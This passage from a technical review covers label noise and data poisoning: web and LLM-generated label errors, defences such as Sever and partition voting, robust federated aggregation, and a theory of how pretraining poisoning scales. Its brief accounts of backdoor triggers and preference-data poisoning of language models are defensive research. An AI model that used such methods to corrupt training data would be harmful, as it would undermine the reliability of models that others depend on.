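| 0% | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 | 90.5 / 89.9 | 90.8 / 90.8 |
| 20% | 63.0 / 58.0 | 68.3 / 60.3 | 69.9 / 69.0 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
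| 40% | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 | 40.4 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 76.9 |
| 60% | 44.6 / 26.0 | 57.6 / 49.0 | 9.1 / 6.8 | 66.2 / 66.2 |
| 80% | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 43.3 / 43.0 |

Web errors did far less damage than simulated ones. The simulated Mini-ImageNet set is a fifth larger, which may explain why its accuracy starts higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors are milder because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another likely reason is that many of the wrong images show things outside the list of classes. Training on a fly labelled as a ladybug does little harm if the test set contains no flies, whereas with a simulated error the network learns a wrong answer about a class in the test. This fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that randomly labelled pictures from outside CIFAR-10 did less harm than mislabelled ones from within it.

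The correctly labeled and mislabeled images came from different collections, so the network might have distinguished them by style. However, the advantage of web errors remained when every training image came from the web.

The results also depend on when training stops. In a second set of experiments, the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. On Mini-ImageNet with 60% wrong labels, its peak accuracy was slightly lower with web errors (78.6%) than with simulated ones (80.5%), but its final accuracy was much higher (70.3% against 40.9%). Pretraining gave this network an unusual advantage, because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet and the network had already learned them from mostly correct labels.

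On Stanford Cars at 60% noise, the pretrained network's accuracy fell from a peak of 47.5% to 32.8% with simulated errors, but only from 73.2% to 71.4% with web errors. Early stopping would therefore have gained less than two points with web errors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that when errors come from the web, networks may not learn the correct pattern before they learn the errors.

### Which robust methods carried over

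The same experiments compared standard training with several other methods, each tuned separately at every noise level. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Bootstrap blends each label with the network's own prediction, and S-model adds a layer that learns how labels flip. MentorNet ignores samples with a high loss, and MentorMix, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, combines MentorNet with mixup. The table shows each method's average gain in peak accuracy over standard training across the ten noise levels, in percentage points.

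| Method | Mini-ImageNet from scratch, simulated | Mini-ImageNet from scratch, web | Stanford Cars pretrained, simulated | Stanford Cars pretrained, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-model | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Dropout | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| Bootstrap | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Mixup | +2.4 | +1.1 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| MentorNet | +3.5 | +0.2 | +5.9 | +0.2 |
| MentorMix | +12.6 | +2.1 | +8.2 | +4.5 |

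MentorNet was the second-best method against simulated errors but barely helped against web errors, probably because a mislabeled image that resembles the class it is labeled as does not have an unusually high loss. Dropout and mixup, which do not try to identify errors, kept more of their advantage.

Web errors also left less accuracy to recover. On Mini-ImageNet, they lowered the accuracy of standard training by an average of 6.0 points from its level at zero noise, compared with 14.8 points for simulated errors. MentorMix recovered most of the loss from simulated errors but only about a third of the loss from web errors. It still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 67.5% on WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million web images with an unknown error rate.

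*Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) recommends starting from a network pretrained on clean data. On Stanford Cars with 60% web errors, this raised the peak accuracy of standard training from 66% to 73%, a larger gain than most of the special methods achieved. Among seven pretrained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better after training on web errors.

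### Labels written by a language model

Language models can label data for smaller and cheaper models, but their error rates vary widely. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to generate realistic label errors for datasets such as a collection of books in 12 categories. Between 25% and 58% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

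Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much such errors would lower accuracy. They trained Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a message, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages to fit chosen answers. The same model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and a message stayed in the dataset only if the two answers matched.

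Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. Random errors could be any wrong label. Confusable errors always used the wrong label that models trained on the original labels ranked as most likely, so questions about logging in, for example, were labelled as questions about passwords. For comparison, they trained a simple linear classifier on word and letter frequencies.

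| Labels changed | Laya | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Laya showed no detectable loss of accuracy at 10% random errors, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, confusable errors reduced its accuracy more than twice as much as random errors did. The linear classifier was also more affected by confusable errors, losing 35 points at 40% confusable errors and about 20 at 40% random errors.

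More data made up for some of the errors, but inefficiently. With 20% random errors, doubling the dataset from 1,413 to 2,818 messages raised accuracy from 79.7% to 83.5%, still below the 84.8% that Laya averaged with 1,413 unaltered labels. According to the fitted learning curve, the full dataset with 20% random errors gave the same accuracy as about 1,100 clean messages. With 20% confusable errors, it matched only about 455.

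Removing the wrong labels would have worked better than outnumbering them with correct ones. About 2,270 labels in the full dataset were still correct after the 20% corruption, and Laya reached 87.0% accuracy with 2,108 clean messages. A perfect filter would therefore have recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

Few errors probably remained in the original labels. Labels from a language model of another family differed from 3.5% of the test labels. If the training labels had the same error rate, the errors would lower accuracy by an estimated 0.1 points if they were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable. When the second model's label differed on a question with unordered options, it was the confusable option about half the time, compared with the 27% expected from random choice. Real errors by language models may therefore be somewhat closer to confusable errors, the more harmful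 kind.

Each result with changed labels comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The language model also wrote the test set, and no person checked it. If the model made the same mistake when writing a message and when answering its question, the error went unnoticed.

### How test errors can reverse a ranking

Random errors in test labels do not change the ranking of classifiers on average, but clustered errors can reverse it if the training labels contain the same mistakes. A model that has learned those mistakes is then marked correct for repeating them.

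Suppose annotators mislabel a certain kind of image, and these images make up a share η of both the training and the test data. A model trained the standard way gives the annotators' wrong label to 90% of these images and the true label to 10%. A model trained with a robust method gives the wrong label to 30% and the true label to 70%, but its accuracy on all other images is 93% instead of 95%.

| η | Standard, noisy test labels | Robust, noisy test labels | Standard, true labels | Robust, true labels |
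|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 86.7% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 80.4% | 78.0% | 88.4% |

Measured against the true labels, the robust method is ten points better than standard training at η = 20%. When the test labels are noisy, however, standard training appears almost unaffected by corruption and the robust method seems to fail.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this effect in ImageNet. They compared 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 test images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large matched the original, wrong label on 19.6% of these images, the highest share of any network, and the corrected label on 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, matched the wrong label on 6.5% and the corrected label on 82.4%. ResNet-18 moved from last place to first in accuracy on these images when the corrected labels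 replaced the original ones.

The way these images were selected may exaggerate the reversal. Both the selection and the suggested corrections came from the predictions of a related network, ResNet-50, which could favour networks that make similar predictions. The images make up about 3% of the test set, and correcting their labels left the overall ranking of the 34 networks essentially unchanged.

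Even a small share of wrong test labels can badly distort results for rare classes. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues simulated testing medical models against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the language model labels all of them correctly but also labels 10% of the healthy patients as ill. The test set then contains 1,900 patients labeled as ill, 900 of whom are healthy. A diagnostic model that makes no mistakes detects only the 1,000 real cases, so it appears to miss 47% of cases even though 91% of the test labels are right.

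## Corruption chosen by an attacker

An attacker can make bad samples support the same wrong answer, as clustered label errors do by accident. The attacker may also be able to change inputs as well as labels. Some defences search the training data for groups of samples that push the model in the same direction. Others limit each sample's influence, so that a given number of poisoned samples provably cannot change a prediction.

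### Why a few coordinated samples can outweigh many random ones

Suppose a model has 400 parameters and 10,000 clean training samples, and every component of the samples' gradients has a variance of 1. A typical gradient has a length of about 20 (√400). Suppose we add 100 bad samples whose gradients also have a length of 20, so none looks extreme. These gradients shift the average by only about 0.02 if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel, but by about 0.2 if they all point the same way. The larger shift is 20 times the ordinary sampling error in any one direction.

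The sum of random gradients grows with the square root of their number, while the sum of coordinated gradients grows in proportion to their number, so 100 coordinated gradients move the model as far as 10,000 random ones. This gap widens as the dataset grows, even if the corruption fraction η stays at about 1%.

| Clean samples | Bad samples | Shift, random directions | Shift, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
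| 10,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

### Random and chosen corruption at the same fraction

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang trained linear support vector machines on data that had passed through an outlier filter. One task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 25,000 reviews with 89,527 distinct words. Adding poisoned reviews equal to 3% of the clean ones raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Simple label flipping was unsuccessful at the same rates and with the same filter.

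For a rough comparison, the linear text classifier in Khan and Misri's experiments lost only about three points of accuracy when 10% of its labels were wrong at random. The theory of label noise also predicts a large difference at 10%: with unlimited data, flips chosen by an attacker can cause up to 20% error, while random flips cause none.

The damage also depends heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image tasks, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. They added poisoned samples equal to 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the resulting training set. With a filter that knew the true average of each class, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. The two classes in each task are far apart, so the filter leaves little room for harmful samples. Film reviews contain many words unrelated to the verdict, which gives an attacker far more ways to influence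 the model without standing out.

### How Sever finds coordinated outliers

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, introduced a method of the same name that adds outlier removal to ordinary training:

1. Train a model in the usual way on all the samples.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, using singular value decomposition.
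4. Give each sample a score, the square of its gradient's component along that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, retrain and repeat.

In the example with 400 parameters, a filter based on the length of each gradient cannot separate the bad samples from the clean ones. But the bad gradients lie about 20 standard deviations from the centre along the direction they share, while nearly all the clean ones lie within three. The bad samples raise the variance in that direction from about 1 to 4.9. With 10,000 samples, chance alone would raise the variance in any direction to only about 1.4, so Sever easily finds that direction.

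Like the Huber gradient estimator, Sever relies on outliers that move the mean also increasing the variance. Bad samples can therefore go undetected only if they stay closer to the rest. At η = 1%, keeping the added variance below 1 limits their distance to 10 and the shift in the average to 0.1. In general, the undetected shift can be of order √η, however many parameters the model has. A filter on length alone allows a distance of about √d for d parameters, and therefore a shift of about η√d, which grows with model size.

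The Huber gradient estimator works at every training step, but Sever applies its filter only after training has settled, because the filter takes more computation than a gradient step and seldom removes anything when run at every step. Either the filter then removes outliers, or the variance is so low that the average gradient must be close to the true one, which means training has stopped near a point where the true gradient is zero. With a convex loss, the model is then close to the best one, but the guarantee is weaker for a neural network because the gradient can also be zero at a poor solution.

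The proof uses a random cut-off, so a sample's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the example, this would remove all 100 bad samples and about 25 clean ones on average. The proof also requires that the clean gradients not vary too much in any direction. Real data often have a few directions with naturally high variance, and Diakonikolas and colleagues name this as a weakness to fix.

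### Sever's results on spam and drug data

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed share of the samples in each. They compared it with six alternatives: no defence, RANSAC, and filters that remove samples with unusual inputs, high losses, large gradients or gradients far from the average. The spam task had 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features each. The drug task, which was to predict protein activity, had 3,084 training samples with 410 features each.

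| Task | Added outliers | Clean data | Sever | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering (test error) | 1% | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The spam figure for Sever is its worst result over all the attacks tried at that level. On the drug data, most of the alternative filters did worse than removing nothing. The outliers' scores were in the middle of the clean samples' range, so these filters removed mostly clean data and gave the outliers more influence.

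Sever did less well on spam data with 3% outliers, where its worst error was 13.53%. The error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, the first model classified some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and they received low scores. These outliers became harmful and detectable only after Sever had removed others. A third round of removal brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less, but the attacks came from the tests with two rounds, so this result does not show how Sever would perform against an attacker who expected three.

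The number of samples to remove also depended on the true share of outliers, which a user would rarely know. On the drug data, Sever removed about twice as many samples as there were outliers. The experiments used only linear models, although Sever can be applied to neural networks.

Results against known attacks are weak evidence of how a defence will perform against attacks that nobody has tried. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, have defeated outlier filters and other heuristic defences. Certified defences instead come with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind and size.

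### Upper bounds on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the most harm that any attack could do to a classifier trained on filtered data. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned samples together. Its total therefore cannot exceed that of any other model, and one well-chosen model is enough to give a limit:

average loss on clean data ≤ average clean loss of the chosen model + r × the highest loss it gives to any sample that can pass the filter,

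where r is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. For example, suppose the chosen model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data, and no sample that can pass the filter has a loss above 0.2. With r = 0.3, the limit is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.08. Under the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 8%.

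For the filter that knew the true class averages, the error limits at r = 0.3 were 7% for the handwritten digits and 10% for dogs and fish. These limits are approximate, because the calculation assumes that test and training losses are close and that the filter does not remove important clean data. The calculation also requires a convex loss and a clean copy of the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

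A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may include poisoned samples, which can shift the averages and therefore the boundary between what the filter keeps and what it removes. Both image datasets remained safe when r was at most 0.05, but at r = 0.3 the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish. The filter failed for the same reason an ordinary average does, so it needs robust estimates of the class averages.

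### Partition-and-vote training

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class that receives the most votes. The defence does not try to identify poisoned samples, but each added or removed sample affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 150 votes for "cat", 90 for "dog" and 10 for other classes. A poisoned sample can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead of 60 by two. After 30 such changes, the vote is tied at 120 each. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any 30 added or removed samples if "cat" wins ties, and any 29 if "dog" does. In general, the guaranteed number of samples is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with one vote first subtracted from the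 lead if the winner would lose a tie. With k models, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee more than k/2.

The guarantee holds only if adding or removing a sample affects no part but its own. The method assigns each sample using its own contents, for example the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding one sample never moves another to a different part. Training must also produce the same model every time from the same samples, in any order. Altering an existing sample counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part.

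If the attacker can change only labels, the images can still be trusted. One network can then learn useful features from all the images without their labels, and each of the k models needs only a few labels to build on those features. An image's label does not affect which part of the training data it belongs to, so changing the label affects one vote rather than two.

### Certified accuracy as poisoning grows

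Certified accuracy is the share of test samples that the vote classifies correctly, with a guarantee that a given number of poisoned samples can't change the classification. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi, including those on a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of poisoned samples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Attacker can change | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned samples |
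|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anything | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Anything | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST | Labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Anything | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Anything | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
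| Traffic signs | Labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

Using more models raises the possible lead but leaves less data to train each one. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a fiftieth of the 50,000 images is already weak. With 50 such networks, the method's certified accuracy starts at 70.2%, falls to 50% at nine added or removed images, and must reach zero beyond 25, half the number of models. Against label changes, the version with 1,000 models starts at 89.0%, falls to 50% at 392 changes (0.8% of the labels), and reaches zero beyond 500.

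These curves are lower limits on accuracy, so an actual attack may do much less damage. They also let the attacker choose a different set of poisoned samples for each test image, whereas a real attack must use the same set for all of them.

A later method, finite aggregation, trains the models on overlapping combinations of smaller parts. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that this raised the certified share of test images by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses* notes that voting defences also protect against backdoors, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers the attacker's chosen output, provided that the pattern has no effect on a model trained on clean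 data.

Bagging, a related defence, trains each model on an independent random sample of the data, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes its guarantees as probabilistic.

All these vote counts assume that a single poisoned sample can change a model's vote. For label changes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many each model can withstand. In the example with 250 models, suppose "cat" wins ties and every model needs at least five changed labels before it switches. Overturning the result takes 31 switched votes, which require at least 155 changed labels, so the guarantee rises from 30 to 154 changed labels.

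With this calculation, fewer, larger parts can give a stronger guarantee. For models trained with strong regularisation, the table shows the median number of label changes that correctly classified test images could withstand.

| Dataset | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 models) | 173 (1,000 models) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 models) | 82 (1,200 models) |

These medians are not comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392 because they leave out misclassified images and come from different base models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Some of its predictions were guaranteed against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the total. A vote among 1,000 models can guarantee at most half as many if one changed label is enough to switch a model's vote. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks, whose predictions follow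 a known formula, but only approximate for real ones.

Guarantees can be much stronger when the task is easy. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version of Levine and Feizi's method kept a certified accuracy of 95.5% with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels (46%) changed. This is presumably because the images separate into two groups without any labels, so labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

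They can also be almost useless when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items in which an attacker can change both labels and links. The smaller datasets had only enough data for about ten parts, and hardly any predictions on them were guaranteed against even one change.

Voting can still help where no guarantee applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests an attack that manipulates 10% of the examples used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against a single model, but in at most 3% against a vote among 20 models. Most or all of the 20 parts of the training data probably contained poisoned examples, so the vote count alone could not have guaranteed this result.

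Some certification methods work with ordinary, unmodified training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a framework that does this by solving an optimisation problem over the possible attacks. Such calculations can require a lot of computation. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact method based on mixed-integer programming was practical only for a few hundred training samples.

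### When an ordinary average beats robust ones

In federated learning, many machines, called workers, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each worker computes a gradient from its own data, and a central server averages the gradients. If an attacker controls a worker and can send any numbers, an ordinary average offers no protection, but robust averages do, and they have become more practical for large models. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes one whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input. In experiments, it neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

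An attacker who can change only the labels on a worker is much weaker. Peng, Li and colleagues showed in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that the ordinary mean can then be a better choice than robust aggregators if the workers hold very different data. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, a sample's gradient is its input multiplied by the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. Those differences cannot exceed 1, so with normal inputs, even completely wrong labels produce a gradient of limited size.

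Suppose one of ten workers is poisoned and the gradients from the other nine average 1. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest of the ten values and averages the rest.

| Honest gradients | Poisoned gradient | Ordinary mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1 | −5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Eight at 0, one at 9 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The trimmed mean removes the poison and gives the right answer when the honest workers agree. When they differ, it also drops the value 9, which may come from the only worker with examples of a certain class. Its error is then 1, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary mean.

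The theory uses two distances from the honest average: A for the furthest poisoned gradient and ξ for the furthest honest one. If a share η of the workers is poisoned, the mean's error is at most ηA, or 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 in both rows of the example. The error of a robust average depends on ξ instead, because unusual honest workers can look like attackers. If all the workers have similar data, ξ is small and robust averages do better than the mean. If each worker holds a different class, ξ is about as large as A.

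For that case, the table gives the squared gradient error that remains after long training, in multiples of ξ² and up to constant factors. FABA repeatedly discards the gradient furthest from the average. Centred clipping limits how much each gradient can change the result.

| Method | Formula | η = 10% | η = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | η² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | η²/(1 − 2η)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
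| FABA | η²/(1 − 3η)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | η | 0.10 | 0.30 |

No method can do better than order η² here without information about which workers are poisoned, so the ordinary mean is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Peng and colleagues trained classifiers with ten workers, one of which had systematically wrong labels. When the data were spread evenly across workers, a linear classifier on MNIST was clearly less accurate with the mean than with the robust methods. When each worker held one class, every method lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least, both on MNIST and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

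*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, where each machine averages its model with those of its neighbours. How well a robust average works in such a network depends on the largest share of poisoned neighbours that any honest machine has. If one machine in ten is poisoned, it can still provide a third of the inputs to a machine with few connections. With a weighted mean, the weights can be set so that every machine has the same total influence across the network, so only the overall share of poisoned machines matters.

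Robust averages can also cut honest machines off from one another. If machines are connected in a line, a poisoned machine in the middle is the only link between the two sides. When its neighbours reject its model, they also lose what it has learned from the other side, including information about classes missing from their own data. A weighted mean keeps some of that information but also lets in some of the corruption.

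The 2026 experiments used three arrangements of ten machines, again with one poisoned. The models were a linear classifier trained on MNIST and an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. When each machine had its own classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate method on two sparsely connected arrangements and among the best on a densely connected one. When the data was spread evenly, most methods came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, and robust averages did better than the weighted mean on one of the sparse arrangements. The weighted mean's advantage also depends on poisoned machines following the training procedure, because a machine that can send an arbitrary model can still move the average by any amount.

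## Corrupted data in language model training

A large language model learns in several stages, and bad data can enter at each one. During pretraining, the model reads billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker rewards the good ones, so the corrupted data are wrong rewards.

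### Measuring the damage to pretraining

Researchers judge a pretrained model by how well it predicts clean text it was not trained on. The loss on each token is the cross-entropy, with the actual next token as the label, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

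Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on clean text and on text with a share η of corrupted tokens. The models they compared had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

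If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 22, Δ is 10%. The results were close to a power law,

Δ ≈ Cη^a,

where C sets the size of the damage and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as the data get cleaner. The table shows what a tenfold cut in corruption achieves at three exponents, assuming that 10% corruption raises perplexity by 10%.

| Exponent a | Rise at 10% corruption | At 1% | At 0.1% |
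|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |

If damage is proportional to the corrupted share of the data raised to some exponent, an exponent of 2 means that removing most of the corrupted text removes nearly all the damage. But with an exponent of 0.5, cutting the corrupted share from 10% to 0.1% still leaves a tenth of the damage.

### The pretraining runs

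The clean text came from C4, a filtered crawl of the web. The models had the following sizes and training budgets.

| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion |
| 1.29 billion | 39.9 billion |

The corrupted text imitated a chat in which the user's message contained a fixed string of unusual characters. In one set of runs the reply was random characters, and in the other it was the French translation of an English document. Halder and colleagues inserted these chats between the clean documents without deleting any, but they kept the training budget the same, so a model at 10% corruption was trained on 10% less clean text than a model trained on clean text alone. They used larger corrupted shares than research on backdoors, where 0.1% is typical, because they wanted to measure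 general damage.

The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, larger models had both a higher exponent and a higher C. Their curves are therefore steeper. A large share of corrupt text harms them more, but cleaning the text also helps them more. If the power laws still hold at low enough corruption, the curves cross, and below that point corruption harms the larger model less.

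The comparison between model sizes is imperfect because the 1.29-billion-parameter model trained on about twice as many tokens as it would have under the formula used for the other models, and longer training also changes the exponent. An exponent measured on one model at one stage of training is therefore a poor predictor of the exponent for another model or stage.

### Why smooth training predicts a square law

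A fractional exponent is surprising because the simplest theory gives exactly 2. Suppose a model has one parameter, u. The loss on clean samples is u², which is lowest at 0, and the loss on bad samples is (u − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − η)u² + η(u − 1)²,

and the minimum is at u = η. The clean loss there is η², so 10% corruption adds 0.01 and 1% corruption adds only 0.0001. The parameter moves in proportion to η, but the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move costs very little.

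Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of parameters under three conditions. The losses must be smooth (in the strict sense that a power series describes them), the clean training loss must curve upwards in every direction at its minimum, and the clean test loss must have its minimum in the same place. If training stops somewhere other than the minimum of the test loss, a term proportional to η also appears, but smoothness still allows only whole-number powers of η.

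A sum of whole-number powers can look like a fractional power over a limited range, so a measured slope between 1 and 2 does not by itself disprove smoothness. For example, η + 10η² rises from 0.011 to 0.2 as η goes from 1% to 10%, an average slope of about 1.26 on a log-log plot. Slopes below 1 are harder to explain this way, since no sum of positive linear and quadratic terms produces them.

### How heavy tails produce fractional exponents

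In the theory, a true fractional exponent arises when the clean data has informative extreme values and the clipping limit depends on the amount of corruption. The tail index q describes how rare the extreme values are. The chance of a value above t falls like t^(−q), so at q = 2, doubling t cuts that chance to a quarter.

Clipping every value at a limit τ discards some of the clean signal, an error of order τ^(−(q − 1)). It also caps each bad sample at τ, so the bad samples together contribute an error of order ητ. A higher limit reduces the first error and increases the second. For q = 2, leaving out constants, the total is

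1/τ + ητ.

At 1% corruption, the best clipping limit is 10, which gives an error of 0.2 and an excess risk of 0.04, the square of the error. At 0.01% corruption, the best limit is 100, the error is 0.02 and the excess risk is 0.0004. Excess risk falls by the same factor of 100 as corruption, so the exponent is 1, as in the linear bound on excess risk for clipped means. For a general tail index q, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which approaches the smooth value of 2 as extremes become rarer.

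This works only if the clipping limit changes with η. If the limit were fixed at 10, an error of 0.1 would remain even without corruption, because clipping discards some of the clean signal.

### Scarce and ample data

The exponent also depends on the number of samples per parameter. Halder and colleagues showed this in a linear regression model simple enough to solve exactly, in which each sample carries information about one randomly chosen parameter. The strength of the clean samples is heavy-tailed. The error in each bad sample's label is proportional to the clipping limit, so the corruption always does as much harm as clipping allows.

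With ample data, every parameter receives many clean samples and a few corrupted ones, so the errors are small and evenly spread. When data are scarce, most parameters receive no corrupted samples, but the few that do have little clean data to offset them. For example, with 1,000 parameters, 1% corruption and a clipping limit of 10, if the damage is evenly spread, every parameter is off by about 0.1 and the average squared error is 0.01. If there is only one sample per parameter, about ten parameters are off by 10 each and the average squared error is 1.

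The harm from bad samples is therefore of order (ητ)² with ample data but ητ² with scarce data. When data is scarce, the error from clipping away clean signal is of order τ^(−q), and choosing τ to balance this against ητ² gives an error of order η^(q/(q + 2)).

| Tail index q | Exponent, scarce data | Exponent, ample data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

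Simulations over this range of tail indices agreed with both formulas. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of samples per parameter decreased. For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the exponent is instead higher when data are scarce.

One dataset can show both behaviours. With 100 samples per parameter, 10% corruption gives each parameter about ten bad samples, which counts as ample. At 0.1% corruption, only about one parameter in ten receives a bad sample. The curve then flattens as η shrinks, so extrapolating from high corruption would underestimate the harm done by small amounts of bad data.

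### From the solved model to language models

All of this is proved for the regression model only. For language models, Halder and colleagues offer a hypothesis in which limited training time plays the part of the clipping limit. Training quickly learns the parameter directions in which the loss curves steeply, and leaves the nearly flat ones largely unlearned. More training recovers more of the clean signal. It also gives the corrupted text more influence in the flat directions, where a weak push eventually moves the parameters a long way. If the clean shortfall shrinks like T^(−β) with training time T, and the influence of the corruption grows like T^γ, balancing the two gives

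a = 2β/(β + γ).

This requires a heavy tail of nearly flat directions. In a model with 168 million parameters trained on up to 3 billion tokens, the number of such directions appeared to follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.33, although the estimates become unreliable for the flattest ones. Combined with the simplest choices for the theory's other constants, this exponent gives a = 1.14. That value is plausible for the larger models, but it barely tests the theory because nobody has measured those constants.

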